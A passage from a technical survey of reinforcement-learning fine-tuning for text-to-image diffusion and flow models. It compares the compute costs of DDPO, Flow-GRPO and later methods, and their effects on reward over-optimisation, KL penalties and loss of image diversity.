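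Black and colleagues also use the guided prediction during updates, so for each denoising step the trainer repeats both evaluations and then runs a backward pass through them. A backward pass usually takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. By that rule of thumb, the updates add the equivalent of another 15 million evaluations, and generation accounts for only about a quarter of the network's total computation.

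The four-hour run used a "v4-64 TPU pod". According to Google Cloud's *TPU v4* documentation, the 64 is the number of TensorCores, not chips. Each chip has two TensorCores, so the pod has 32 chips and the run took 128 chip-hours, or about nine seconds of one chip's time per picture, including the updates. Each chip can perform at most 275 trillion operations per second, so the run used no more than about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations, and probably far fewer, since chips rarely run at their peak. At the average power that Google measured, 170 watts per chip, the chips would have used about 22 kilowatt-hours of electricity.

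For the tasks that used LLaVA, a separate machine with eight Nvidia A100 GPUs produced the descriptions. If it was in use for a full four-hour run, it added 32 GPU-hours to the 128 TPU chip-hours, a substantial part of the total compute, though the two units are not directly comparable. Measuring the size of a JPEG file takes almost no compute. These figures exclude the runs needed to find good settings, such as the unusually small clip range, and the time people spent looking for the last good checkpoint.

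Black later released a version that trains only LoRA weights and needs less than 10 GB of GPU memory. DDPO can therefore run on an ordinary graphics card, but the card still has to generate all the images. The method also remained slow. In one comparison, the RAFT paper reported 415 minutes for DDPO and 8.4 minutes for RAFT, which trains on the best of a model's own samples.

Much of the work per picture is avoidable. Because Xue and colleagues train on finished pictures instead of the denoising steps that produced them, they can use a faster sampler and train on only a few noise levels. In their main experiments, each picture took 14 sampling steps without guidance and 6 noise levels in training, whereas DDPO used 50 guided steps for both sampling and training. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, their method needed 28 GPU-hours to reach the PickScore that Flow-GRPO reached in 956. On the larger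 model FLUX, the reduction was smaller, from 339 GPU-hours to 50. These figures measure the time needed to reach a given reward, and a method that raises the reward faster may also over-optimise sooner.

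## Flow-GRPO: near-perfect benchmark scores, and what was lost

DPOK and DDPO rely on the noise that a diffusion model adds at each denoising step. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium is a flow-matching model, and such models normally add no noise after the start. Liu and colleagues therefore had to change how the model samples before they could train it with GRPO. Their method, Flow-GRPO, brought some benchmark scores close to the maximum. They also released the trained models, so other researchers could look for losses that the benchmark scores did not show.

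### Making a deterministic model random

In a flow-matching model, the noisy picture is xₜ = (1 − t) × picture + t × noise, so t = 1 is pure noise and t = 0 is the clean picture. The network predicts the velocity v, which is the noise minus the picture. At each step, the sampler uses v to move a short way towards the clean picture. The starting noise determines the whole path, including the finished picture.

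GRPO can't work well with this sampler. GRPO needs the probability of each step under the current and old models, which takes a lot of computation when the steps are deterministic. It also learns by comparing different attempts at the same prompt, and only the starting noise would make them differ.

Liu and colleagues replaced the sampler with one that adds noise along the way. For a step of length Δ towards the clean picture, the rule is

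xₜ₋Δ = xₜ − [ v + (σₜ² / 2t) × (xₜ + (1 − t) v) ] Δ + σₜ √Δ ε,

where ε is fresh Gaussian noise and σₜ = a √(t / (1 − t)) sets its strength. The expression xₜ + (1 − t) v is the network's estimate of the noise in the current picture, as substituting the definitions of xₜ and v confirms. So each step removes a little more of the old noise than usual and puts some new noise in its place.

For example, if t = 0.5, a = 0.7, Δ = 0.1 and the network's estimate is exact, an ordinary step reduces the noise from 0.5 to 0.4. The new rule removes a further 0.049, leaving 0.351, then adds fresh noise of size 0.221. Independent noises combine by their squares, so the total is √(0.351² + 0.221²) = 0.415, close to the 0.4 of the ordinary step. The gap disappears as the steps get shorter. In that limit the two samplers produce the same distribution of pictures, but the new one can reach many different pictures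 from the same starting noise.

Each step is now a Gaussian with a known centre and width, so GRPO can compute the step's probability. The KL penalty has the same simple form as in DPOK. The constant a sets the amount of noise, which controls how much the model explores. On the text-rendering task, training was slow at a = 0.1 and sped up as a rose to 0.7, with no further benefit at 1.0. Too much noise ruined the pictures, so every reward was zero and the training failed.

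### Ten steps in training, forty in use

Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium normally takes 40 steps to make a picture, but Flow-GRPO trains on pictures made in 10. These pictures have drifting colours and blurred details. They still work as training samples because GRPO only compares the scores of the 24 pictures made for each prompt, and all 24 are made in 10 steps.

Liu and colleagues cut the number of sampling steps used in training from 40 to 10, which made training more than four times as fast on all three tasks they tried, with no loss of final reward. They ran this comparison without a KL penalty. Cutting further to five steps gave no consistent speedup and sometimes slowed training. After training, the model goes back to the ordinary 40-step sampler, which adds no noise. The improvements carry over because the same network supplies the velocity in both samplers.

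The training used 24 Nvidia A800 GPUs and LoRA weights of rank 32. Xue and colleagues give 956 GPU-hours for a Flow-GRPO run on PickScore, which would take about 40 hours on 24 GPUs if the chips were comparable.

### Gains on three tasks

The three tasks were GenEval, text rendering and human preference as measured by PickScore. For GenEval, an object detector checks each picture and gives partial credit, so drawing three giraffes instead of four earns 0.75. The model's GenEval score rose from 63% to 95%, above GPT-4o's 84%. The largest gain was in placing one object relative to another, from 24% to 99%.

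For text rendering, each prompt specifies the words to show on a sign. The reward is 1 minus the fraction of characters that are wrong, and it rose from 59% to 92%.

The GenEval gains also extended beyond the training prompts. In a separate run, Liu and colleagues trained on 60 kinds of object and tested on 20 others, and the score on those 20 rose from 64% to 90%. A model trained to draw two, three or four objects drew five or six correctly 48% of the time, up from 13% before training.

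Flow-GRPO trained models for each task with and without a KL penalty, then checked for damage by scoring the pictures they made for the more varied prompts of DrawBench. In the table, the task score is for the trained task and the other columns are for DrawBench. UnifiedReward is another model of human preference.

| Trained on | KL penalty | Task score | Aesthetic | DeQA quality | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
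|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 3.33 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 3.51 |
| GenEval | No | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 2.94 |
| Text rendering | Yes | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 3.42 |
| Text rendering | No | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 3.15 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 3.66 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 3.57 |

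Without the penalty, training on GenEval or text rendering lowered every DrawBench score. This is reward over-optimisation, since an ugly picture can still get full marks for object detection or text recognition. *GARDO* (2025) also found that Flow-GRPO raised the text reward while real image quality fell. With the penalty, the task scores were almost the same, and the quality scores stayed close to the original model's or improved.

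Training on PickScore without the penalty left the quality scores intact but caused the diversity collapse described earlier. Liu and colleagues report that the penalty prevented this collapse.

The Flow-GRPO paper concludes that the method causes very little loss of quality or variety. The table supports the claim about quality, at least on average, but none of its scores measures variety. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, measured variety on the released GenEval model, with 64 pictures for each of 256 prompts. The DreamSim diversity score fell from 0.302 to 0.155 on GenEval prompts. It also fell from 0.274 to 0.189 on DrawBench prompts, which are outside the training task.

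### Whether a KL penalty is only early stopping

Black and colleagues left the KL penalty out of DDPO. They justified this by citing *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), in which a result on language models suggested that a KL penalty may have the same effect as stopping training earlier.

To track the true quality of a model's answers during training without collecting a huge number of human ratings, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human raters and called its score the gold score. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, then trained a language model to score highly on one of these smaller models. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the training reward kept rising.

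Gao and colleagues repeated the training with several KL penalty weights and plotted the gold score against the divergence from the starting model. All the runs followed the same curve, so stopping an unpenalised run early would have given the same gold score as a penalised run at the same divergence. They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

Liu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for images. With a suitably weighted penalty, training reached the same reward as it did without one and preserved image quality, but took longer. Stopping the unpenalised run early might also have preserved quality, but at a lower reward. Some prompts showed reward hacking even with the penalty.

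Scores from the end of training don't show whether the unpenalised model deteriorated before or after it reached 0.95. Passaro and colleagues avoided this problem in experiments with RAM, a newer training method, by comparing runs at the first saved version to reach a given reward. The table shows their results for text rendering at a reward of 0.96, averaged over three runs. Drift is the distance between the tuned and original models' pictures for the same prompts. The original model's diversity was 0.258.

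| KL weight | Relative training time | Drift | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 219 | 0.128 |
| 4 | 1.85 | 138 | 0.185 |
| 5 | 2.05 | 137 | 0.192 |

At the same reward, the heavier penalties gave less drift and more variety, but training took about twice as long. Every run stopped as soon as it reached the target, so early stopping can't explain the difference. With a penalty weight of 6, not all three runs reached 0.96, so the benefit has a limit. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) also found that a moderate penalty reduced early reward hacking and improved the final score on GenEval2.

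The language-model result and the image results can be reconciled because their rewards differ in how directly they measure the goal. Gao and colleagues also found that a penalty gave a higher training reward for the same amount of drift, but this didn't help them because their training reward was only a rough guide to the gold score. On GenEval, the reward measures something the developer wants, such as a dog to the right of a chair, so more reward for the same drift is a real gain. The warning from Gao and colleagues probably matters more for rewards like PickScore, which only predict what people would prefer.

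### Counting correct pictures prompt by prompt

An average score can hide losses on individual prompts. It also doesn't show whether the model gained a new ability or became more reliable at one it already had. In *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, Zhang and Liu (2026) investigated both issues in the released Flow-GRPO models.

They used the 553 official GenEval prompts, none of which appears in Flow-GRPO's training set. Each model made 32 images per prompt from the same 32 random seeds. An image counted as correct only if it had exactly the requested number of each object, whereas the official rule usually allows extra objects. The stricter rule lowers the average score from 0.64 to 0.51 for the original model and from 0.94 to 0.91 for the tuned model.

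For each prompt they calculated pass@k, the probability that at least one of k pictures is correct. If m of n pictures are correct, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k pictures from n. Suppose a model makes eight pictures and two are correct. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight, and 15 of these include only incorrect pictures. So pass@4 is 1 − 15/70 = 0.79, although pass@1 is only 0.25.

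If training only makes the model more reliable, the original model should match the tuned model when given more attempts. So Zhang and Liu looked for the smallest number of attempts, k, at which the original model's pass@k matches the tuned model's pass@1.

| Skill | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@32 before | pass@32 after | Attempts needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.84 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4 |
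| Two objects | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 10 |
| Counting | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 8 |
| Colours | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 5 |
| Spatial relations | 0.16 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 1.00 | More than 32 |
| Colour of each of two objects | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 8 |
| All prompts | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 31 |

### Sharpening and unlocking

Zhang and Liu call the improvement in the first four skills "sharpening", because the original model could already solve nearly all of these prompts within 32 attempts and training made correct pictures much more frequent. They call the improvement in spatial relations "unlocking", because the tuned model solves prompts that the original model never solved. Colouring two objects correctly improved in both ways. The overall figure of 31 attempts is misleading, because five skills need between 4 and 10 and spatial relations need more than 32.

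The original model failed all 32 attempts on 31 of the 100 spatial prompts. The tuned model solved these 31 prompts 93% of the time, about as often as it solved the other spatial prompts. When asked for a dog to the right of a tie, the original model usually drew a dog wearing the tie. Both objects appeared in 30 of its 32 pictures, but never in the right arrangement.

A model that succeeds on a prompt 5% of the time would still fail all 32 attempts about one time in five, so 32 failures don't prove that the model can't do it. Zhang and Liu therefore generated 128 pictures with the original model for every spatial prompt. Its pass@128 was 0.89, below the tuned model's 0.94 with a single picture.

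GRPO can only learn from differences within a group. If a prompt has a 1% success rate, 79% of groups of 24 pictures will contain no success, and the model can't learn the correct arrangement from those groups. The model can't search more widely either, because the sampler fixes the amount of noise.

To explain this, Zhang and Liu propose that success on one prompt improves the model's performance on others. All prompts share the same network, so the model can learn about "left of" in general from a success on "a cup left of a book". Spatial prompts made up 41% of the training prompts, so the model had many chances to learn this way. Black and colleagues had seen something similar with DDPO. The original model never managed to draw "a dolphin riding a bike", so they concluded that the fine-tuned model could only have learned to do so from success on other prompts.

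Zhang and Liu tested the explanation with two small training runs, each on a single GPU. One run, on most GenEval skills, took 27 GPU-hours and 14,000 pictures and raised pass@1 on unseen prompts from 0.51 to 0.56. Almost all of this gain came from prompts the original model could already solve.

The other run used only spatial prompts and took 108 GPU-hours and 95,000 images. The trained model began to solve prompts that the original model had always failed, reaching 41% where both objects had appeared in training and 13% where at least one was new. This suggests that sharpening comes first and that the model learns spatial relations object by object, although one run of each kind is weak evidence.

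The released text-rendering model also improved in both ways. Its pass@1 for exactly correct text rose from 0.19 to 0.64, and it correctly rendered 37 of the 42 texts that the original model had failed on every attempt.

### What the tuned models lost

On these prompts, Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty caused almost no forgetting. Of the 553 prompts, only "a person and a snowboard" lost more than 0.1 in success rate. It fell from 25 correct pictures out of 32 to 21, a drop small enough that it could be chance. The original model got every picture right on 24 prompts, and the tuned model got at least 96% right on each of them.

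The model trained without a penalty has nearly the same average but lost more than 0.1 on ten prompts. The table shows how many pictures out of 32 were correct for some of the prompts where the two tuned models differ most.

| Prompt | Original | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A white sandwich | 9 | 27 | 1 |
| A cow and a horse | 9 | 30 | 3 |
| A red umbrella and a blue couch | 24 | 31 | 9 |
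| A purple bear | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| A brown orange | 0 | 0 | 31 |

The white sandwich is a clear loss, because training with the penalty made the model much better at it. The two tuned models' success rates differ by more than 0.1 on 117 prompts. The model without the penalty does better on 62 and worse on 55, so the differences almost cancel in the average.

The penalty can also preserve mistakes, or at least what the detector counts as mistakes. Asked for a purple bear, the original model draws a purple toy, which the detector labels a teddy bear instead of a bear. The model still drew the toy after training with the penalty. Without the penalty, it learned to draw the animal, but it also gave every picture the same pale background and used nearly the same composition for all pictures of a given prompt.

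Even with the penalty, the model lost much of its variety. Zhang and Liu used the image-recognition network DINOv2 to measure how far apart eight pictures for the same prompt were. Over 200 prompts, the average distance fell from 0.36 to 0.24 after tuning. Some of this fall could come from the tuned model making fewer wrong pictures, which can be wrong in many different ways. But most of it is a real loss of diversity, because the distance still fell from 0.34 to 0.24 when they compared only correct pictures, on the 127 prompts where both models had at least three.

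### Paying for training or for extra samples

If the original model sometimes produces a correct picture, a developer can skip the training, generate several pictures and use the detector to choose the best one. Zhang and Liu calculated how much of the tuned model's gain this would recover.

| Pictures to choose from | Five other skills | Spatial relations |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 76% | 26% |
| 8 | 90% | 41% |
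| 32 | 97% | 63% |

The difference comes from how often the original model succeeds. On a counting prompt that it gets right half the time, eight attempts will almost always include a correct picture. On spatial prompts it succeeds only 16% of the time on average, and on many it almost never does, so often none of the eight pictures is correct. Training helps more with a skill like this, where successes on some prompts can improve results on others.

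For the other skills, the choice between training the model and selecting from eight pictures depends largely on compute. Training takes a large amount of compute once, while selection multiplies the compute for every delivered picture by about eight. In a comparison in *SGA-Flow-GRPO* (2026), Flow-GRPO took 4,800 training steps to reach 0.92 on GenEval. The released settings that Zhang and Liu list produce 1,152 pictures for every two updates. If each training step is one update, the run would generate about 2.8 million pictures, compared with 50,000 for DDPO.

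By a rough estimate from these numbers, training uses less compute than choosing among eight pictures once more than about 450,000 pictures are delivered. Generating a training picture takes 10 network evaluations. The update trains on 9 of those steps, each requiring compute equal to about three evaluations, plus one for the reference model. That makes about 46 evaluations per training picture, or about 127 million for the whole run. Choosing among eight pictures means generating seven extra ones at 40 steps each, which adds 280 evaluations per delivered picture.

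Selection also has the advantage of leaving the model unchanged. The chosen pictures come from the original model, whose correct pictures are more varied than the trained model's. But selection needs a way to judge pictures whenever the model is used. A detector can check for four giraffes, but it is much less useful for a prompt like "a quiet street after rain". Training and selection here both rely on the same detector, with no human ratings, so neither would correct the detector's errors.

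### Abilities outside the training task

All 553 prompts in the audit resemble the training prompts. Each describes a photo of one or two kinds of everyday object in a given number, colour or position. The audit can therefore show that the model kept its ability to draw a blue umbrella, but it is weak evidence about portraits, oil paintings or crowded scenes. The DrawBench scores cover a wider range of prompts, but because they are averages, they could hide the kind of uneven loss that appeared without the penalty.

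Liu and colleagues tested the model trained on GenEval on T2I-CompBench++, a broader test of scenes with several objects. It improved in six of seven categories, while its texture score fell from 0.734 to 0.724. This is encouraging, but T2I-CompBench++ measures much the same skills as GenEval.

*DiffusionNFT* (2025) tests unrelated abilities more directly. It reports the scores of Flow-GRPO models trained on one reward when they are evaluated on the others. These models started from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium without guidance.

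| Model | GenEval | Text rendering |
|---|---|---|
| Original, without guidance | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Original, with guidance | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Trained on GenEval | 0.97 | 0.30 |
| Trained on text rendering | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Trained on PickScore | 0.54 | 0.60 |

Whether the GenEval model got worse at rendering text depends on the baseline. Its text score rose from 0.12 to 0.30, so the training itself did not reduce this ability. But the original model scores 0.59 with guidance, which is how people normally use it. Switching from that to the GenEval model would give much better object placement but about half the text accuracy. The text-rendering model shows no such loss on GenEval, though its GenEval score was measured with guidance switched back on because training on text alone had hurt its other scores.

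## Keeping variety and cutting training time in later image methods

Models tuned with Flow-GRPO lost much of their variety even with a KL penalty, and a single run could take hundreds of GPU-hours. Some later methods are meant to preserve variety and general quality, and others to reduce compute. These aims can conflict, because one of the better ways to keep variety requires the model to generate twice as many images.

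### Leaving the early steps alone

A diffusion model settles the layout of a picture in its early, noisy steps and the details later. Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar (2024), in *Avoiding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models Fine-Tuned with Reinforcement Learning*, tested which steps DDPO changes most. They began each picture with a DDPO-tuned model and switched to the original model partway through. Most of the difference between the two models came from the early steps, and switching after the midpoint changed little.

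Hierarchical reward fine-tuning (HRF) starts training partway through the denoising chain. It takes a picture, adds noise back up to a chosen step, generates several continuations and applies DDPO only to the remaining steps. The layout is largely fixed by that step, so the reward mostly affects the details. A variant, HRF-D, picks the starting step automatically by weighing the gain in reward against the distance from the original pictures.

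The experiments used a generator of faces. The table includes the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of picture a set contains.

| Model | Aesthetic score | Vendi score | File size (larger is better) | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.11 | 10.34 | 17.26 | 10.34 |
| DDPO | 5.55 | 4.55 | 21.59 | 8.63 |
| HRF | 5.18 | 9.89 | 23.81 | 9.84 |
| HRF-D | 5.41 | 9.59 | 38.77 | 10.30 |

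On the aesthetic task, HRF kept nearly all the variety but made only about a sixth of DDPO's gain in reward. This is weak evidence that HRF preserves variety, because a model that has barely changed will keep it anyway. HRF-D is better evidence because it made two-thirds of DDPO's gain and kept 93% of the original Vendi score. On the file-size task, it beat DDPO on both reward and variety. But faces all have much the same layout, and fixing the layout early would make it hard to teach a model to put a dog to the right of a tie.

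### Rewarding pictures for being different

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, trace diversity collapse to the training objective. When training maximises the reward minus β times the KL divergence, the best possible model gives each picture the probability

p(picture) = p_ref(picture) × exp(reward / β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference model draws two pictures equally often, and they score 0.9 and 0.8. With β = 1, the best model draws the first one 1.1 times as often as the second. With β = 0.01, it draws it about 22,000 times as often. As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the single highest-scoring picture, a distribution known as a Dirac delta.

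On-policy training adds to the problem because the trainer estimates the penalty from the current model's own samples. Once the model stops generating a style, training has no samples of that style with which to restore it.

DRIFT gives each picture a bonus for its average DreamSim distance from the other pictures for the same prompt. It caps the bonus because a noisy or broken picture is also far from the rest. It then converts the bonus into a separate advantage and adds this to the ordinary advantage with a weight of 0.5 or 0.6.

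DRIFT's diversity bonus can change which model is best, although the paper offers a proof that it doesn't. The proof relies on a standard result in which the bonuses along a path cancel out, but DRIFT's bonuses add up to an extra reward for the finished picture. Suppose picture A scores 0.90 with a diversity of 0.2, and picture B scores 0.85 with a diversity of 0.5. With a bonus weight of 0.5, the totals are 1.00 and 1.10, so B ranks higher. The bonus therefore trades some reward for variety, and in the paper's tests, too large a weight slowed the rise in reward.

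DRIFT also changes which pictures the model learns from. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the model generates 16 pictures per prompt, and the trainer keeps a group of eight that look alike. Discarding unusual pictures is meant to protect variety. The reasoning is that a lone high-scoring picture would get a very large advantage and pull the whole model towards it. When both versions generated 16 pictures, training on the selected eight gave a DreamSim diversity of 0.58, against 0.47 for training on all 16, and a higher reward. Training took 28% longer than when the model generated only eight pictures.

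The last change adds random noise to the numerical form of the prompt during the early denoising steps. This exposes the model to a wider range of pictures in training, and it raised the diversity measures by 3% to 15%. Adding the noise only after training made no noticeable difference.

Liu, Li and colleagues tested the full method on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with 40 pictures for each of 40 prompts. The reward is PickScore, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Recall is the share of the original model's pictures that have a close match among the tuned model's.

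| Model | Reward | DreamSim diversity | Vendi score | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.17 | 0.65 | 72.7 | 1.00 |
| GRPO | 0.74 | 0.38 | 36.2 | 0.07 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.74 | 0.40 | 39.1 | 0.08 |
| GARDO | 0.85 | 0.44 | 43.1 | 0.14 |
| DRIFT | 0.91 | 0.47 | 44.0 | 0.17 |

DRIFT had the highest reward and the most variety of the tuned models, but it only partly prevented the collapse in variety. DreamSim diversity still fell by more than a quarter, and five in six of the original model's pictures had no close match among DRIFT's. The paper's largest headline gain, 81%, is an average improvement in recall over competing methods that scored between 0.07 and 0.14. The paper compared DRIFT with the KL penalty at only one weight, 0.001, so a heavier penalty might have kept more variety.

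### What the diversity measures miss

DreamSim combines three image-recognition networks and adjusts them to match human judgements of similarity. Its diversity score is the average distance between pairs of pictures, which can hide clusters. If a set of 40 consists of 20 copies each of two pictures, 400 of its 780 pairs still differ, so the average is over half the distance between the two. The Vendi score, which estimates the number of distinct kinds of picture, would be about two. DreamSim diversity also rises when some pictures are wrong. DRIFT uses DreamSim diversity as part of its training signal, so the other measures are better evidence in its case.

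LPIPS, an older measure, compares two pictures position by position, using the internal features of a recognition network. It detects differences in texture and local structure well. But moving the same dog to the other side of the frame can also produce a high LPIPS distance, so a high distance doesn't guarantee varied content.

Neither distance measures whether a tuned model still covers the original model's range. CADS, a sampling method that adds noise to the prompt and requires no training, raised the DreamSim diversity of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 0.75 to 0.78. Its recall was only 0.66, although some of that shortfall could come from comparing two different sets of samples. In the face experiments, training with DDPO for small files raised the Vendi score from 10.3 to 13.0. This extra variety is also a departure from the original model, so Barceló and colleagues treat a score close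 to the original's as the best result.

### Limiting each update by its divergence

Flow-GRPO limits each update by clipping the ratio between a step's new and old probabilities. *Flow-DPPO* explains mathematically why this ratio is a poor guide to how much the model has changed. Each sampled step contains random noise, so the logarithm of its ratio is also random, with mean −D and standard deviation √(2D), where D is the KL divergence between the step's old and new probability distributions.

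If D is 0.02, the mean is −0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so the noise is ten times the signal. With a clip range of 0.8 to 1.2, about 31% of samples would fall outside the range by chance, even though the model has moved equally far for all of them.

The trainer can calculate D exactly with almost no extra computation, because it has already computed the means of both versions. Flow-DPPO drops a sample from the update only if D is above a threshold and the update would push the step further in the direction it has already moved. The second condition holds when the ratio is above 1 for a good picture or below 1 for a bad one. Flow-DPPO always allows updates that pull the model back, and training collapsed without this exception. Like clipping, this method limits each update but not the total drift.

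The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after training only on GenEval2, a harder successor to GenEval. The last two columns show human-preference scores on prompts outside the training task. GRPO-Guard is a rival method that corrects the average of the ratios, and CPS is a sampler that adds less noise.

| Method | GenEval2 | PickScore, other prompts | HPSv2, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
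| Original | 12.4 | 19.99 | 0.210 |
| Flow-GRPO | 56.6 | 19.33 | 0.206 |
| GRPO-Guard | 85.8 | 19.94 | 0.214 |
| DiffusionNFT | 64.5 | 20.24 | 0.239 |
| Flow-DPPO | 78.9 | 20.45 | 0.253 |
| Flow-DPPO with CPS | 84.1 | 20.50 | 0.246 |

Flow-DPPO scored much higher than Flow-GRPO on the task. On other prompts, it ended above the original model, while Flow-GRPO ended below it. The paper describes this as less catastrophic forgetting. The two scores measure how much people would like the pictures, so they can't be used to detect the loss of a specific ability such as writing legible text. The experiments also didn't measure how much pictures made from the same prompt varied.

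Flow-DPPO's advantage is less consistent than the paper suggests. GRPO-Guard had the best GenEval2 score on this model. On FLUX.1-dev, Flow-DPPO's PickScore on other prompts was 21.60, below Flow-GRPO's 21.85 and the original model's 21.91. On FLUX.2 klein, GRPO-Guard lowered that score from 20.05 to 18.45, while Flow-DPPO raised it to 21.27. Flow-DPPO therefore seems to help most where the alternatives are unstable.

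### The same score with and without a penalty

In *dFlowGRPO*, Wan, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) extended Flow-GRPO to models that build a picture from discrete tokens, as a language model builds text. Their base model, FUDOKI, represents a picture as 576 tokens and revises many of them at each step. They trained it on GenEval twice, once with a KL penalty and once without.

Both runs reached 0.93 after 3,300 updates. On the more varied DrawBench prompts, the model trained with the penalty did better on most of the other quality and preference scores. The model trained without it still beat the original on five of these scores and fell only slightly on the aesthetic score, whereas Flow-GRPO without a penalty had lowered every DrawBench score.

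The penalty also added little training time. On eight H100 GPUs, the first 100 updates took 2.02 hours with it and 1.91 hours without it. At those rates, a full run would take about 530 GPU-hours instead of 500. Unlike the heavier penalties that Passaro and colleagues tested, it didn't slow learning.

In broader tests, the penalised model showed little loss on average. Its overall score on DPG-Bench, which uses long and complicated prompts, went from 77.95 to 77.86. Its score in one category, labelled "other", fell from 72.4 to 68.0, so it may have lost some ability that the average does not show. FUDOKI can also answer questions about pictures, but Wan and colleagues do not report whether training it to generate images affected that ability.

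### Sending the gradient through the sampler

Policy-gradient training uses only one number per picture, so the trainer has to compare many pictures to find which changes raised the score. If the reward comes from a neural network, the trainer can instead calculate how each pixel affects the score and trace that effect back through the denoising steps to the model's weights. Clark, Vicol and colleagues did this in 2023 with DRaFT (direct reward fine-tuning) and reported better results than reinforcement learning on a range of rewards.

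DRaFT mainly reduces the number of pictures needed for training, because each one gives a much more detailed training signal. But it has to store or recompute the intermediate results of every step it traces back through, which takes memory or time. One version reduces this by tracing back through only the last step or last few steps, so the early steps that set the layout get no direct signal.

The reward must also be differentiable, meaning that a tiny change in a pixel produces a measurable change in the score. PickScore is differentiable, but a count of detected giraffes or an exact text match is not. Precise gradients also make flaws in a reward model easier to exploit. Jena and colleagues trained this way and still used a KL penalty.

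### Training on a few steps

Flow-GRPO trains on nearly every step of each sampled picture. *MixGRPO*, which Li, Cui and colleagues published in 2025, adds randomness in only a few steps, trains on those alone, and uses the ordinary deterministic sampler for the rest. This reduces the computation needed for each update. The paper reports nearly 50% less training time than DanceGRPO, a close relative of Flow-GRPO, and 71% less for a version that also generates pictures with a faster sampler.

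By the earlier rough estimate, Flow-GRPO needs the equivalent of 46 network evaluations per training picture, 10 to generate it and 36 to update the model on nine steps. *Flow-DPPO* used MixGRPO's idea and updated the model on only three steps, chosen at random from the first half of the chain. This reduces the update to 12 evaluations and the total to 22.

The model gets no direct training on the skipped steps, and the pictures in a group have fewer chances to diverge. In *Flow-DPPO*'s version, training also concentrates on the early steps, where Barceló and colleagues found DDPO had its largest effect. There is little reason to expect this shortcut to protect variety.

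### Training on re-noised pictures

*DiffusionNFT* doesn't train on the sampler's steps at all. It generates a picture, scores it, mixes the finished picture with fresh noise and trains the network to predict the velocity, as in pre-training. Xue and colleagues' method also trains on finished pictures, but DiffusionNFT learns from bad ones in a different way. In its simplest form the loss is

r × ‖v_new − v‖² + (1 − r) × ‖(2v_old − v_new) − v‖²,

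where v is the true velocity, v_old and v_new are the old and new predictions, and r runs from 0 for a bad picture to 1 for a good one. Suppose the old prediction is 0.5 and the true value is 0.6. For a good picture the loss is smallest when the new prediction is 0.6. For a bad one it is smallest at 0.4, an equal distance in the opposite direction.

DiffusionNFT doesn't need to store the sampler's path or train on each of its steps. Any fast sampler can generate the pictures, and the method works without guidance, which halves the evaluations per generation step. *DiffusionNFT* reports that the method was up to 25 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO. On GenEval it reached 0.98 within 1,000 updates, whereas Flow-GRPO took more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. The method doesn't compute exact step probabilities, so it can't use Flow-DPPO's limit in its present form.

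### Why the speed-ups do not multiply

MixGRPO's twofold saving and DiffusionNFT's 25-fold saving can't be multiplied to make training 50 times as fast, because both come from reducing the compute needed to train on the sampler's steps. DiffusionNFT doesn't train on those steps at all, so adding MixGRPO would not reduce that compute further.

Multiplying two methods' speed-ups gives the wrong total even when the methods reduce different parts of the computation. In the count above, training on three steps reduces 46 evaluations to 22, a speed-up of 2.1. Using each picture for two updates instead of one halves the generation evaluations per update from 10 to 5, which alone gives a speed-up of 1.1. Together they leave 17 evaluations, a speed-up of 2.7 rather than the product of about 2.3, because generation is a larger share of the work once training has been reduced.

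This arithmetic also holds only if the number of updates stays the same, which it often doesn't. In *Flow-DPPO*'s tests with each batch used twice, Flow-GRPO levelled off or got worse, while Flow-DPPO kept improving. Extra work per update can also shorten total training time. Wan and colleagues estimate each probability ratio from several random draws. With 24 draws instead of one, each update took 38% longer, but the model reached a PickScore of 22.50 in 29 hours, compared with 22.47 in 38 hours with one draw.

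The published figures also use different baselines and end points. *MixGRPO* uses DanceGRPO as its baseline, while *DiffusionNFT* uses Flow-GRPO with guidance. In *Flow-DPPO*'s experiments, Flow-GRPO already included MixGRPO's shortcut, and DiffusionNFT's final GenEval2 score was only moderately higher, at 64.5 against 56.6. Final scores can't be converted into a speed-up, but they suggest that the advantage depends heavily on the set-up. A method that reaches a target reward sooner may also have lost more variety by then, which most of these comparisons don't measure.

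### The cost of finding out

The main results in *Flow-DPPO* took about 90,000 GPU-hours, and additional tests brought the total to about 140,000, equivalent to one GPU running for 16 years. The paper lists 28 training runs for its main settings, an average of roughly 3,200 GPU-hours each. The GPUs were Nvidia H20s, which do far less arithmetic per hour than the H100s Wan and colleagues used. By contrast, Liu, Li and colleagues ran all their experiments on a machine with two RTX 4090 graphics cards.

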